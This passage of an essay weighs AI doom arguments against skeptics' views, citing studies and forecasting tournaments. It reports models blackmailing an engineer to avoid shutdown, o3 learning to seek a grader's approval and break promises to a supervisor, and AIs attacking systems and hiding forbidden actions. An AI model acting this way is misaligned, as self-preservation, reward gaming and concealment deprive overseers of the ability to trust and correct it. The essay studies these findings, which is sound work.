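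In 2025, Anthropic published the result that most closely matches Omohundro's prediction. Its researchers gave models from several companies fictional dilemmas, and some of the models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes the reasoning from one such case. The model had been instructed to serve American interests, and it reasoned that it had to prevent its own decommissioning because it could not serve them afterwards. The result also counts against LeCun's expectation that engineers would leave such drives out, since nobody at Anthropic had put this one in.

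The tests show that models can behave this way, but they are poor evidence of how often they do. Anthropic advises caution about the rates it reports from a similar exercise, because its researchers were looking for interesting failures and tailored the scenarios to the models tested.

Apollo Research, a group that tests AI for deception, worked with OpenAI on a more controlled experiment. Companies now train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever scored well. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell from a model's behaviour whether it is following the developers' wishes or the grader's criteria.

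Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They had a language model write thousands of fake documents, including news articles and company memos, in which the grader preferred one style of Python code and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another on a set with the preferences swapped. The documents described what people and graders liked but never showed an AI acting on it, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. Both copies then did ordinary coding tasks. If each copy wrote in the style it thought the grader liked, its belief about the grader's preference was determining its choice.

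They tried this on versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a single training run, which was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the documents described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership and didn't mention the grader, the results changed comparatively little over the run. So training had not just made the model more responsive to any authority.

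The researchers then repeated the experiment with honesty in place of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using that tool. The table shows the share of attempts in which it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | After documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task | After documents in which the grader rewards honesty |
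|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern.

To check the method, the researchers also trained three models, one to please users, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. Redwood Research, another safety group, supplied a model it had trained to cheat on coding tests, and the method measured an average shift towards the grader of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

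The evidence that reward-seeking grows comes from one training run and mostly from short tasks. The growth was clear in two of the four main coding tests and uncertain in the other two. OpenAI also does not release models like this one, which had no safety training. Still, the study confirms that training can give a model a motive its developers did not intend, which is the second step of the doom argument. It is also relevant to the dispute over whether friendly behaviour reveals friendly motives. After learning that the grader rewarded honesty, the late version kept its word 91% of the time, so a tester who saw only those results would have thought it trustworthy.

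The study does not confirm Omohundro's and Bostrom's prediction about power, because its method can't show why a model seeks the grader's approval. The model might seek it for its own sake, or to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding retraining. Only the second motive is the kind Bostrom warned about.

Some skeptics would have expected this result too. Barnett and colleagues count reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a high score, among the most plausible future risks, because existing models already do it. They also insist that "you do get what you train for", and in one sense o3 fits that claim, because it was rewarded for finishing tasks and learned to finish them. But its developers had rewarded something slightly different from what they wanted, which proponents of the doom arguments have long said would happen.

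### What proponents did not foresee

Proponents were most clearly wrong about the kind of AI that arrived. Their older examples usually involved a machine that took one simple goal literally. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI that must make people smile paralyses their faces into permanent grins. Today's language models can recognise that nobody wants this, and they mostly do what the user meant. Barnett and colleagues are right that the theory did not lead Yudkowsky and Soares to expect such models.

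Bostrom partly answered this objection in 2014, when he wrote that such an AI might understand what its programmers had meant and still not care, because its goal would be the one they had actually given it. So a model that understands instructions does not contradict him. A model that also follows them is harder to reconcile with his account, though his point about weak AIs cooperating allows for it. The failed prediction hurts proponents' reputation as forecasters more than it weakens the argument, which never depended on early models being disobedient.

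Some proponents accept the encouraging evidence about present models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2025) wrote that most current models are "pretty well aligned". He said he would probably choose what the model Claude 3 Opus would want after long reflection over what a typical human would. He remained very worried about future models, and ten months later he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

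Yudkowsky and Soares's book also contains a story that already looks dated. Its AI, Sable, can solve one of the most famous open problems in mathematics by the time it finishes training. Kraus points out that Sable's makers do no real safety testing and that the world of the story has no meaningful AI regulation. Real models reached that level of mathematics in 2026, by which time AI companies were routinely testing their models for misalignment and outside groups were testing some of them before release. Yudkowsky and Soares offered the story as an illustration rather than a forecast, so it can't fail as a forecast can. But the story does help their case by having nobody react sensibly.

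More serious evidence against the second step comes from Anthropic's attempts to get rid of the blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4, one of the company's models, on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resists temptations very similar to those in the tests. The rate of misbehaviour, averaged over three tests, fell only from 22% to 15%. When they used transcripts in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more such transcripts to about 1%.

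They got the same improvement from a dataset one twenty-eighth the size that looked nothing like the tests. In this dataset, a user faces a moral dilemma and the AI only gives advice. The model trained on it also did better than the others in a separate, broader check for misbehaviour.

In another experiment, they trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In further experiments, improvements from training on such documents persisted through a later round of reinforcement learning.

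Yudkowsky and Soares had written that nobody could realistically foresee what a mature AI would want, and that its preferences were "vanishingly unlikely" to match human ones, however it was trained. They meant a much more powerful AI, but their theory gives no obvious reason to expect a little ethical advice to improve a model's conduct in situations it had never seen. Barnett and colleagues, who expect engineers to find and fix problems, would have been less surprised by such an improvement.

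However, part of the same study supports the proponents. Training on imitations of the tests improved the scores on those tests without reducing misbehaviour on separate audits, so a company that relied on the scores would have overestimated its progress. Kutasov and colleagues do not think their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating, which is roughly the problem in the o3 experiment. They also describe the alignment of superintelligence as unsolved.

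Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside models, has since given a gloomier assessment. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reported that AIs, including Claude, had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. These incidents happened outside fictional dilemmas, so they cannot be dismissed as products of an artificial test.

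Lindsey's findings are compatible with those of Kutasov's team, because some methods carry over to new situations and others don't. Anthropic needed a lot of trial and error to find some that do. This result falls between what skeptics should expect if alignment is ordinary engineering and what proponents should expect if present methods are hopeless.

### Alien drives or human ones

The two sides also read the same incidents differently. Yudkowsky and Soares say that training gives AIs "alien drives" that mostly, but not entirely, coincide with being helpful. As evidence, the online appendix to their book lists six kinds of misbehaviour, including the blackmail, cheating on coding tasks, antisemitic outbursts by Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, and excessive flattery of users by a version of ChatGPT. They say that their theory predicts just such cases, and that the cases contradict the idea that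 AIs are easy to make nice.

Barnett and colleagues reply that all the behaviour on the list is recognisably human. People blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after a real person. They add that the behaviour is rare, as it is among humans. They also argue that Yudkowsky and Soares should accept superintelligent AIs with morals similar to ours if they would accept superintelligent humans.

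The incidents count against the idea that it is easy to make AIs nice. They are much weaker evidence that the AIs' drives are alien, because a person threatened with death might also resort to blackmail, and so, according to Omohundro's theory, might an AI with almost any goal.

Kutasov and colleagues found better evidence by changing the scenario. Claude misbehaved considerably more when the AI in it was not called Claude. They concluded that the model took the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AIs tend to in science fiction, because its safety training had barely covered situations in which it acts on its own. Its behavior improved after it read about kinder AIs, which supports this conclusion. An AI that resisted shutdown to protect a fixed alien goal should have behaved the same whatever its name. Barnett and colleagues therefore have the stronger argument about the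 blackmail.

Their case is weaker for reward-seeking, which grew during reinforcement learning and is harder to blame on stories. In an example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a late version of o3 was asked for a random odd number. Stray data in the prompt suggested that a grader was rewarding even numbers, and the model answered 4. The researchers chose this example because it was striking. Students also write what they think an examiner wants, so people do something similar, but the model need not have learned it from them. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow as companies do more reinforcement learning. If they are right, human writing may explain less of models' misbehaviour than it did in 2025.

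A human-like AI would not necessarily be safe. Many people have done terrible things once nobody could stop them. The comparison with enhanced humans is reassuring only if the AIs resemble decent people and still do when they have far more power than anyone has had.

### How *AI 2027* has done

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the most useful test of whether proponents will commit to specific predictions, because it gave dates and numbers. In its scenario, AI fully automates coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo checked its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on schedule. In July they raised the 65% figure to about 75%.

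Some predictions came close. OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reached about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion. Others were too high. In the scenario, AI scores 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, but the best model scored 74.5%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey whose respondents also overestimated the score, expecting 88% by the end of the year when the actual figure was 81%. So Todd's finding that forecasters underestimated the speed of progress does not hold for every measure.

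Lifland and Kokotajlo graded themselves fairly strictly. Averaging their individual predictions would have given 75%, but they thought that was a worse indicator and led with the lower number. They also disclosed an error in one of their original graphs. Progress on long coding tasks was on pace with the corrected curve, but at only two-thirds of the pace of the published one.

They have since changed their forecasts several times. In February, the slower pace implied a leap to superintelligence between about mid-2028 and mid-2030. By April, Kokotajlo had moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, because models were improving faster than he had expected. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

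The largest change came in November, after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI's contribution was five months ahead of the original scenario. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of such a large speed-up by then had been less than 4%. They all now expect that in 2027 AI will be able to replace every human researcher at an AI company, unless people deliberately slow down.

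Forecasters who announce that their own model failed, and by how much, do the opposite of what Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of doing. But the size of the swing is a reason for caution. METR's report was the biggest single influence on the new dates, and METR considered any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times plausible. If later measurements differ from its estimate, the dates may move back.

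The grades also cover only part of the scenario, namely its predictions about benchmarks, revenue and computing power and its descriptions of how people use AI. The dates for the part in which a misaligned AI deceives its makers and later kills almost everyone have not yet arrived. Good grades for 2025 make the scenario's forecasts of faster AI progress more credible, but they add little to the case for its ending.

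### Forecasts as company plans

Recht thinks the forecasters deserve no credit even for their correct predictions, such as that AI would get better at coding. He calls scenarios like *AI 2027* "design documents, not forecasts", because they collect the ambitions of engineers and executives, whose companies then spend trillions of dollars on achieving them.

He is right that companies are choosing to pay for fast progress and could stop. But a prediction based on their plans can still fail. A builder can rely on a blueprint because others have built similar houses, whereas nobody knew in 2024 whether the spending would produce a solution to a Millennium Prize problem. Most AI researchers thought it would not do so for decades. Superforecasters could read the same speeches, but they predicted less accurately than people who took the speeches more seriously.

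Kokotajlo's earlier work is also hard to explain as copying from insiders, because he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021, before OpenAI hired him. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, someone who read the 2021 piece in 2025 without checking the date might have taken it for a slightly garbled history of the previous four years. Alexander, who writes that blog, is a friendly judge because he helped write *AI 2027*, but the 2021 text is public and anyone can compare it with events.

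Recht's explanation is weakest for misbehaviour. He says that the companies want a machine god to rule the Earth, by killing us or keeping us as pets, but he can document only their ambition to build very powerful AI. No company set a target for blackmail or broken promises. Anthropic worked to remove the blackmail after its researchers found it, so the prediction came true there against the company's wishes.

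The forecasters do not share the companies' plan either. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause or a substantial slowdown, ideally followed by an international agreement. Wennerberg (2026) complains in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* that they do not oppose superintelligence altogether, and the future they recommend does end with people building one around 2040, once they are confident that they can align it. He also suspects that such scenarios are partly advocacy. They may be, but that does not change how *AI 2027*'s numbers compare with what happened.

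A different worry about self-fulfilling predictions has better support. If Claude learned from science fiction how a threatened AI behaves, people who wrote about dangerous AI may have helped produce the behaviour they were warning about. The blackmail would then be weaker evidence for Omohundro's theory, because a model could have copied it from a story without having any lasting goal to protect. The behaviour would be just as dangerous in a model with real power, but easier to correct, since Kutasov and colleagues reduced it partly by training the model on better stories.

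## Whether proponents and skeptics expect different things in the near term

How much the blackmail experiments count against skeptics depends on what skeptics had expected. Since 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute has been asking both sides to give their expectations as probabilities. Its researchers include Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who first identified superforecasters.

### The 2022 tournament

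From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They made forecasts, explained them to one another and could then revise them. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so it paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and for correctly predicting what other participants would say.

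*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% and 2.13%.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in months of argument. Some participants blamed the format, in which they argued about dozens of questions in slow comment threads, and about half of the experts dropped out. The experts were also an unusual group, since about 42% had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

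The most and least worried forecasters also agreed to a surprising extent on 45 shorter-range questions. They seemed to expect much the same near future but to disagree about what would follow from it.

### Eleven skeptics and eleven worriers

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that both would accept. Rosenberg and colleagues chose 22 people because they disagreed. In the tournament, the eleven skeptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had each put the chance of AI causing extinction below 1%. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well. The institute expected each of them to put the risk above 10%, and found many of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

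They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for a million years. This definition is narrower than AI doom, which also includes an AI taking permanent control but leaving billions of people alive.

Over eight weeks, the median estimate fell from 25% to 20% in the concerned group and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the skeptics. Six people in the concerned group lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after GPT-4's release, not because of the skeptics' arguments.

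Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result well. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's case. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have brought agreement. Scholars in other fields also rarely convert each other through adversarial collaboration. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of those who had taken part in such collaborations reported that someone's beliefs had shifted.

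The main task was to find events before 2030 that would change people's minds. The researchers selected 33 of about 250 ideas for quick forecasts and four for longer ones. Participants estimated how likely each event was, and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated how likely each participant should consider catastrophe if the event did not happen.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event (concerned / skeptics) | Concerned group's chance of catastrophe (if it happens / if not) | Skeptics' chance of catastrophe (if it happens / if not) |
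|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.10% |
| Four peer-reviewed examples of AIs adopting subgoals such as self-protection | 65% / 14% | 21% / 21% | 0.15% / 0.10% |
| The US government requires tests before AI is deployed | 80% / 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
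| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.20% / 0.12% |

Each figure is a separate median, so a row need not describe any one person's beliefs.

The two groups expected different things. The concerned group thought compulsory testing was eight times as likely as the skeptics did. But compulsory testing would not have changed the median person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe in either group.

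The same was true of the examples of self-protection, which are close to what Anthropic's blackmail tests later produced. The concerned group expected them much more than the skeptics did, which makes it look like the better forecaster. But one of its members thought such examples were too easy to produce to mean much, and a skeptic said they would only stop people from trusting AI to act on its own. The blackmail results were therefore a partial success for the proponents' theory, but by their own accounts neither group would have treated them as important evidence about doom.

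### What one answer is worth

The question that most reduced disagreement between the groups was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AIs can replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues measured a question's value by how much its answer should reduce the disagreement between two people, allowing for how likely each answer was. Their example was a skeptic and a concerned participant, with the aliases Blake and Yael.

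| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If METR finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The calculation needs a single probability for the finding. Rosenberg and colleagues turn 15% and 31.5% into odds and take their geometric mean, which comes to 22.17%. The expected gap is then

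0.2217 × 30.3 + 0.7783 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 percentage points

This is about one point less than the present gap. The researchers measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, which gives more weight to changes in small probabilities. On that scale, the answer removes 5.35% of the disagreement, which they express as 1.2 points.

If METR found the abilities, Blake and Yael would move further apart, because Yael's estimate would rise by almost eight points and Blake's by only 0.02 points. The expected gap between them shrinks only because METR will probably not find them, which would lower Yael's estimate.

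Even this small narrowing depends on whose probabilities one uses. With Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because Yael cannot consistently expect the evidence to be reassuring on average, while with Blake's 15% it is 20.9 points. All of the expected narrowing therefore comes from their disagreement about what METR will find. Their figures also imply that neither considers the finding strong evidence, since its likelihood ratio is about 1.5 for Yael and 1.1 for Blake.

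If the finding occurred, the median skeptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave the finding only a 1% chance, so it adds little to the expected change. The median concerned participant would stay at 25%, partly because people in that group disagreed about what the finding would mean. Some thought it would show that dangerous AI was close, and others were reassured that evaluators would have caught the problem in time.

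### Why the gap is so hard to close

Both groups expected AI to become very capable. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median skeptic in 2450. Skeptics expected some important tasks to keep requiring people, robots to lag behind software, and companies to adopt new technology slowly.

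The two groups were much closer on a wider set of bad outcomes over a thousand years, which included extinction, AI halving the population and a severe fall in human well-being. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that at least one would happen, and the skeptics gave 30%. They differed more on the chance of this happening before 2100, which the concerned group put at 35% and the skeptics at 7.6%. With estimates this high, these skeptics could not call the whole danger a Pascal's mugging, and one of them said that "a 1% risk is a high risk".

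Other differences had little to do with AI. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone is hard, while the concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which skeptics distrusted as a way of forecasting. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary suggested that this last difference might come from the positions themselves, since people who expect a break with the past have to explain why and can't just point to history. That is plausible, but it doesn't make long arguments more reliable.

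The groups also trusted different people. Of the questions that would be resolved before 2030, the one that would most change the concerned group's estimates was whether five well-known alignment researchers, including Nate Soares, would become less worried. For the skeptics, it was whether superforecasters would become more worried. Riley, a concerned participant, would lower a 30% estimate of the risk to 15% if the alignment researchers became less worried, and raise it to about 34% if they did not. Claire, a skeptic who put the risk at one in a billion, would stay there either way. Neither Riley nor Claire expected the researchers to become less worried, so the answer would probably leave their estimates further apart.

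### Which early events would matter most

In the institute's other search for useful questions, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which plausible events would greatly change their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI. A conditional tree starts with one such event, branches on whether it happens, and adds to each branch the later event that would matter most. The interviews produced 75 questions, which eight superforecasters then rated.

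The ratings compare each question with a perfect one, whose answer would reveal whether AI causes extinction by 2100. The highest-rated question, at 6.3%, was whether AI would cause large numbers of deaths, followed by an ineffectual response. The second, at 3.6%, was whether AI would cause an administrative disaster by 2030, such as freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for over a year or keeping at least 5% of its voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Whether developers would have to shut down an expensive AI that had sought power by 2050 scored 1.6%.

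McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten, and those about events before 2030 were on average nine times as informative. So the two views are hard to test partly because forecasters usually ask the wrong questions. The superforecasters were mostly interested in actual harm, while the experts also wanted to know whether anyone had succeeded in aligning advanced AI. The exact scores don't mean much, since they come from quick forecasts by only eight raters. The top-rated event is also itself a disaster, so a society that waits for it will get the evidence only after many people have died.

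### What has happened since

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. In July 2025 AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%. Both groups underestimated AI progress, as did most forecasters in Todd's later review, but superforecasters underestimated it more than experts did.

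This did not carry over to the other subjects. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended existing trends. The more worried forecasters were about as accurate as the rest, with correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-term risk all close to zero. These results are weak evidence about anyone's judgement of AI doom, because the scores also covered subjects such as the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity.

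Most of the 2023 questions run until 2030, but events already bear on some of them. AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics, which both groups had thought unlikely, especially the concerned group. By the groups' own figures, this should barely change how worried the skeptics are and should make the concerned group slightly less worried. The skeptics' forecast on compulsory testing looks more accurate so far, since none of the main bills in Congress to regulate the most advanced AI had become law by early December 2026.

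The evidence on the METR question is more troubling. Lindsey reported that AIs have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions. To meet the question's criteria, an AI must also be able to copy itself, gather resources and escape deactivation. But in 2023 the median skeptic put the chance of this at only 1%, which looks too low given these attacks.

### Betting on the end of the world

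Pinker told Alexander that he would rather see bets on verifiable predictions than a debate. Someone who bets on extinction can't collect after winning, so the skeptic has to pay first.

In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Yudkowsky. Caplan paid him $100, and Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. This amounts to a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation that Yudkowsky doesn't have to repay if everyone dies. Someone who would otherwise borrow at a higher rate should accept the bet even if they think doom is impossible. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed at 2% above inflation instead, the bet would be worth taking only if he thought doom by 2030 was at least 35% likely.

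Larger bets create another problem, because a skeptic who lends a large sum will want to know that the proponent can repay it. A proponent who has to keep the money safe until 2030 gains little from having it early, but if the proponent spends it, the skeptic may never get it back. Refusing a large bet is therefore poor evidence that someone doesn't believe in doom. The tournament's organisers avoided this problem by paying people to predict one another's forecasts, but someone can do that well without predicting the events themselves accurately.

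Bets on earlier events can pay out normally. Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor have bet on whether a machine will pass the Turing test, by convincing judges that it is human, before the end of 2029. But when McCaslin's superforecasters rated a question based on this bet, it scored only 0.27% on the scale where the deadliest event scored 6.3%. Kurzweil also expects intelligent machines to be wonderful, so his winning the bet would do little to support the doom argument.

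Disasters short of extinction would make better bets, if the two sides agree in advance on how to settle them. Pinker bet the astronomer Martin Rees that no act of bioterrorism or laboratory accident would cause a million casualties in an event beginning by the end of 2020. Covid caused far more than a million, but when the deadline passed nobody knew for certain whether it had come from a laboratory. A bet about deaths caused by AI could be just as hard to settle if people disagreed about whether the AI or its user was to blame.

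### Telling the two views apart in time

No single question that will be answered by 2030 is likely to settle the dispute. Several answers together might narrow it more, but Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask participants how they would react to a combination. If ten questions each removed 5% of the remaining gap between the two sides, about 60% of the original gap would be left, and more if the questions overlapped.

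One of the skeptics thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance. A finding by METR that moved the median skeptic to 1% could therefore bring the two sides much closer on policy, even if their estimates of p(doom) remained far apart.

The two sides also differ in how they could discover a mistake. If people are still firmly in charge in 2050, the concerned group's expectation that AI would displace them by about 2045 will have failed. If the skeptics are wrong, events like those in the METR question may be their only warning before a catastrophe. AIs that copy themselves, gather resources and resist deactivation outside a test would not prove that doom was coming, but skeptics considered such events so unlikely that seeing them would be a good reason to reconsider.

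## How high the estimates of doom are, and whether they mean anything

Asking skeptics to reconsider a 1% forecast assumes that the 1% meant something. The usual reply to the Pascal's mugging objection makes the same assumption about higher estimates, because it relies on people putting the chance of doom at 10% or more. If they have no basis for those figures, the reply is much weaker.

### What surveys and panels have found

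The best-known survey of AI researchers is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led four times since 2016. Her team ran the latest round in 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at big AI conferences took part, most of them academics. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

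In the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents, the median answer to that question was 5%. This doesn't necessarily mean researchers became more worried between rounds. IFLScience reported that 41.2% to 51.4% of the 2023 respondents gave an answer above 10%, depending on how the survey worded the question.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel as well as tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts, who come from industry, academia and policy and make forecasts every month. In its ninth wave, in May and June 2026, the panel considered a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the details.

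In September the Forecasting Research Institute began asking AIs similar questions. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which takes the median forecast of four leading models. Each model searches the web and submits a probability with a short explanation. At launch, the forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5%, from Anthropic's Opus 5, to 7.5%, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

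| Who | Outcome | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | Over half say at least 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same | No date | Median 5% |
| Expert panel, mid-2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | Median 0.3% / 2% / 5% |
| AIRO, September 2026 | AI causes a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | Median 0.47% / 6% / 12.3% |

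### What prominent people say

Individuals' estimates differ far more. Scribner (2026) collected several for Axios in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, published the day after Coxon's post, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) has a longer list. Other estimates come from Alexander, Pinker and The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

| Person | Outcome | By when | Estimate |
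|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | "Doom" | No date | 99.99% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027* | AI kills everyone | No date | About 80% |
| Scott Alexander, *AI 2027* | AI wipes out humanity | No date | 20% to 33% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Something goes badly wrong for civilization | No date | 10% to 25% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | "Doom" | No date | 10% to 20% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | More than 10% |
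| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | Human extinction | No date | At least 10% |
| Yann LeCun | "Doom" | No date | Less than 0.01% |

Only Hubinger's figure is for doom by a particular time. The list is also a poor guide to what informed people generally think, because journalists tend to ask those who already have strong views.

### Different questions, different answers

Much of the spread comes from asking about different outcomes. The institute's experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage. They gave a 2% chance to one that kills a tenth of humanity. Either figure could appear in a headline as the chance of an "AI disaster", although the first is 31 times the second.

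A study by MIT and the University of Queensland, which used a definition between these two, asked 272 experts to estimate the chance of catastrophic harm from 24 kinds of AI risk between 2025 and 2030. Scribner reports that they put the chance of such harm from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5% if companies carry on as they are, about 70 times the panel's 0.3%. But "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights (University of Queensland, 2026). A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people.

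One person can hold different estimates for different outcomes. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. He put the chance that most humans die within ten years of the invention of powerful AI at 20%, and the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in that time at 46%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives only the 46%, in a list with other people's estimates of extinction.

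The meaning of an estimate can change when others repeat it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Amodei put the odds of events going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%. The quotation mentions neither extinction nor a date. Yet when the Forecasting Research Institute introduced AIRO, it attributed to Amodei a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. It then contrasted this with its experts' 2% by 2050, so part of the gap comes from different definitions.

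Estimates need to be compared over the same period as well as for the same outcome. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% covers the next ten years, while AIRO's 12.3% runs to 2100. Drawing a straight line between AIRO's forecasts for 2030 and 2050 gives about 2% by the autumn of 2036, and doing the same for the median expert gives about 0.8%. Hubinger's estimate is therefore more than ten times the median expert's. Different definitions can't explain this gap, because Hubinger's outcome, killing everyone, includes killing a tenth of humanity and so can't be more likely.

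The estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, using almost the same question as Grace's. Before the event, the median answer was about 50%, ten times the median among the AI researchers in 2023. People who go to an event about AI and extinction are probably more worried than most. Psychologists have also found that people often say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea, so some of the audience may not have meant an even chance.

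### Answers that do not fit together

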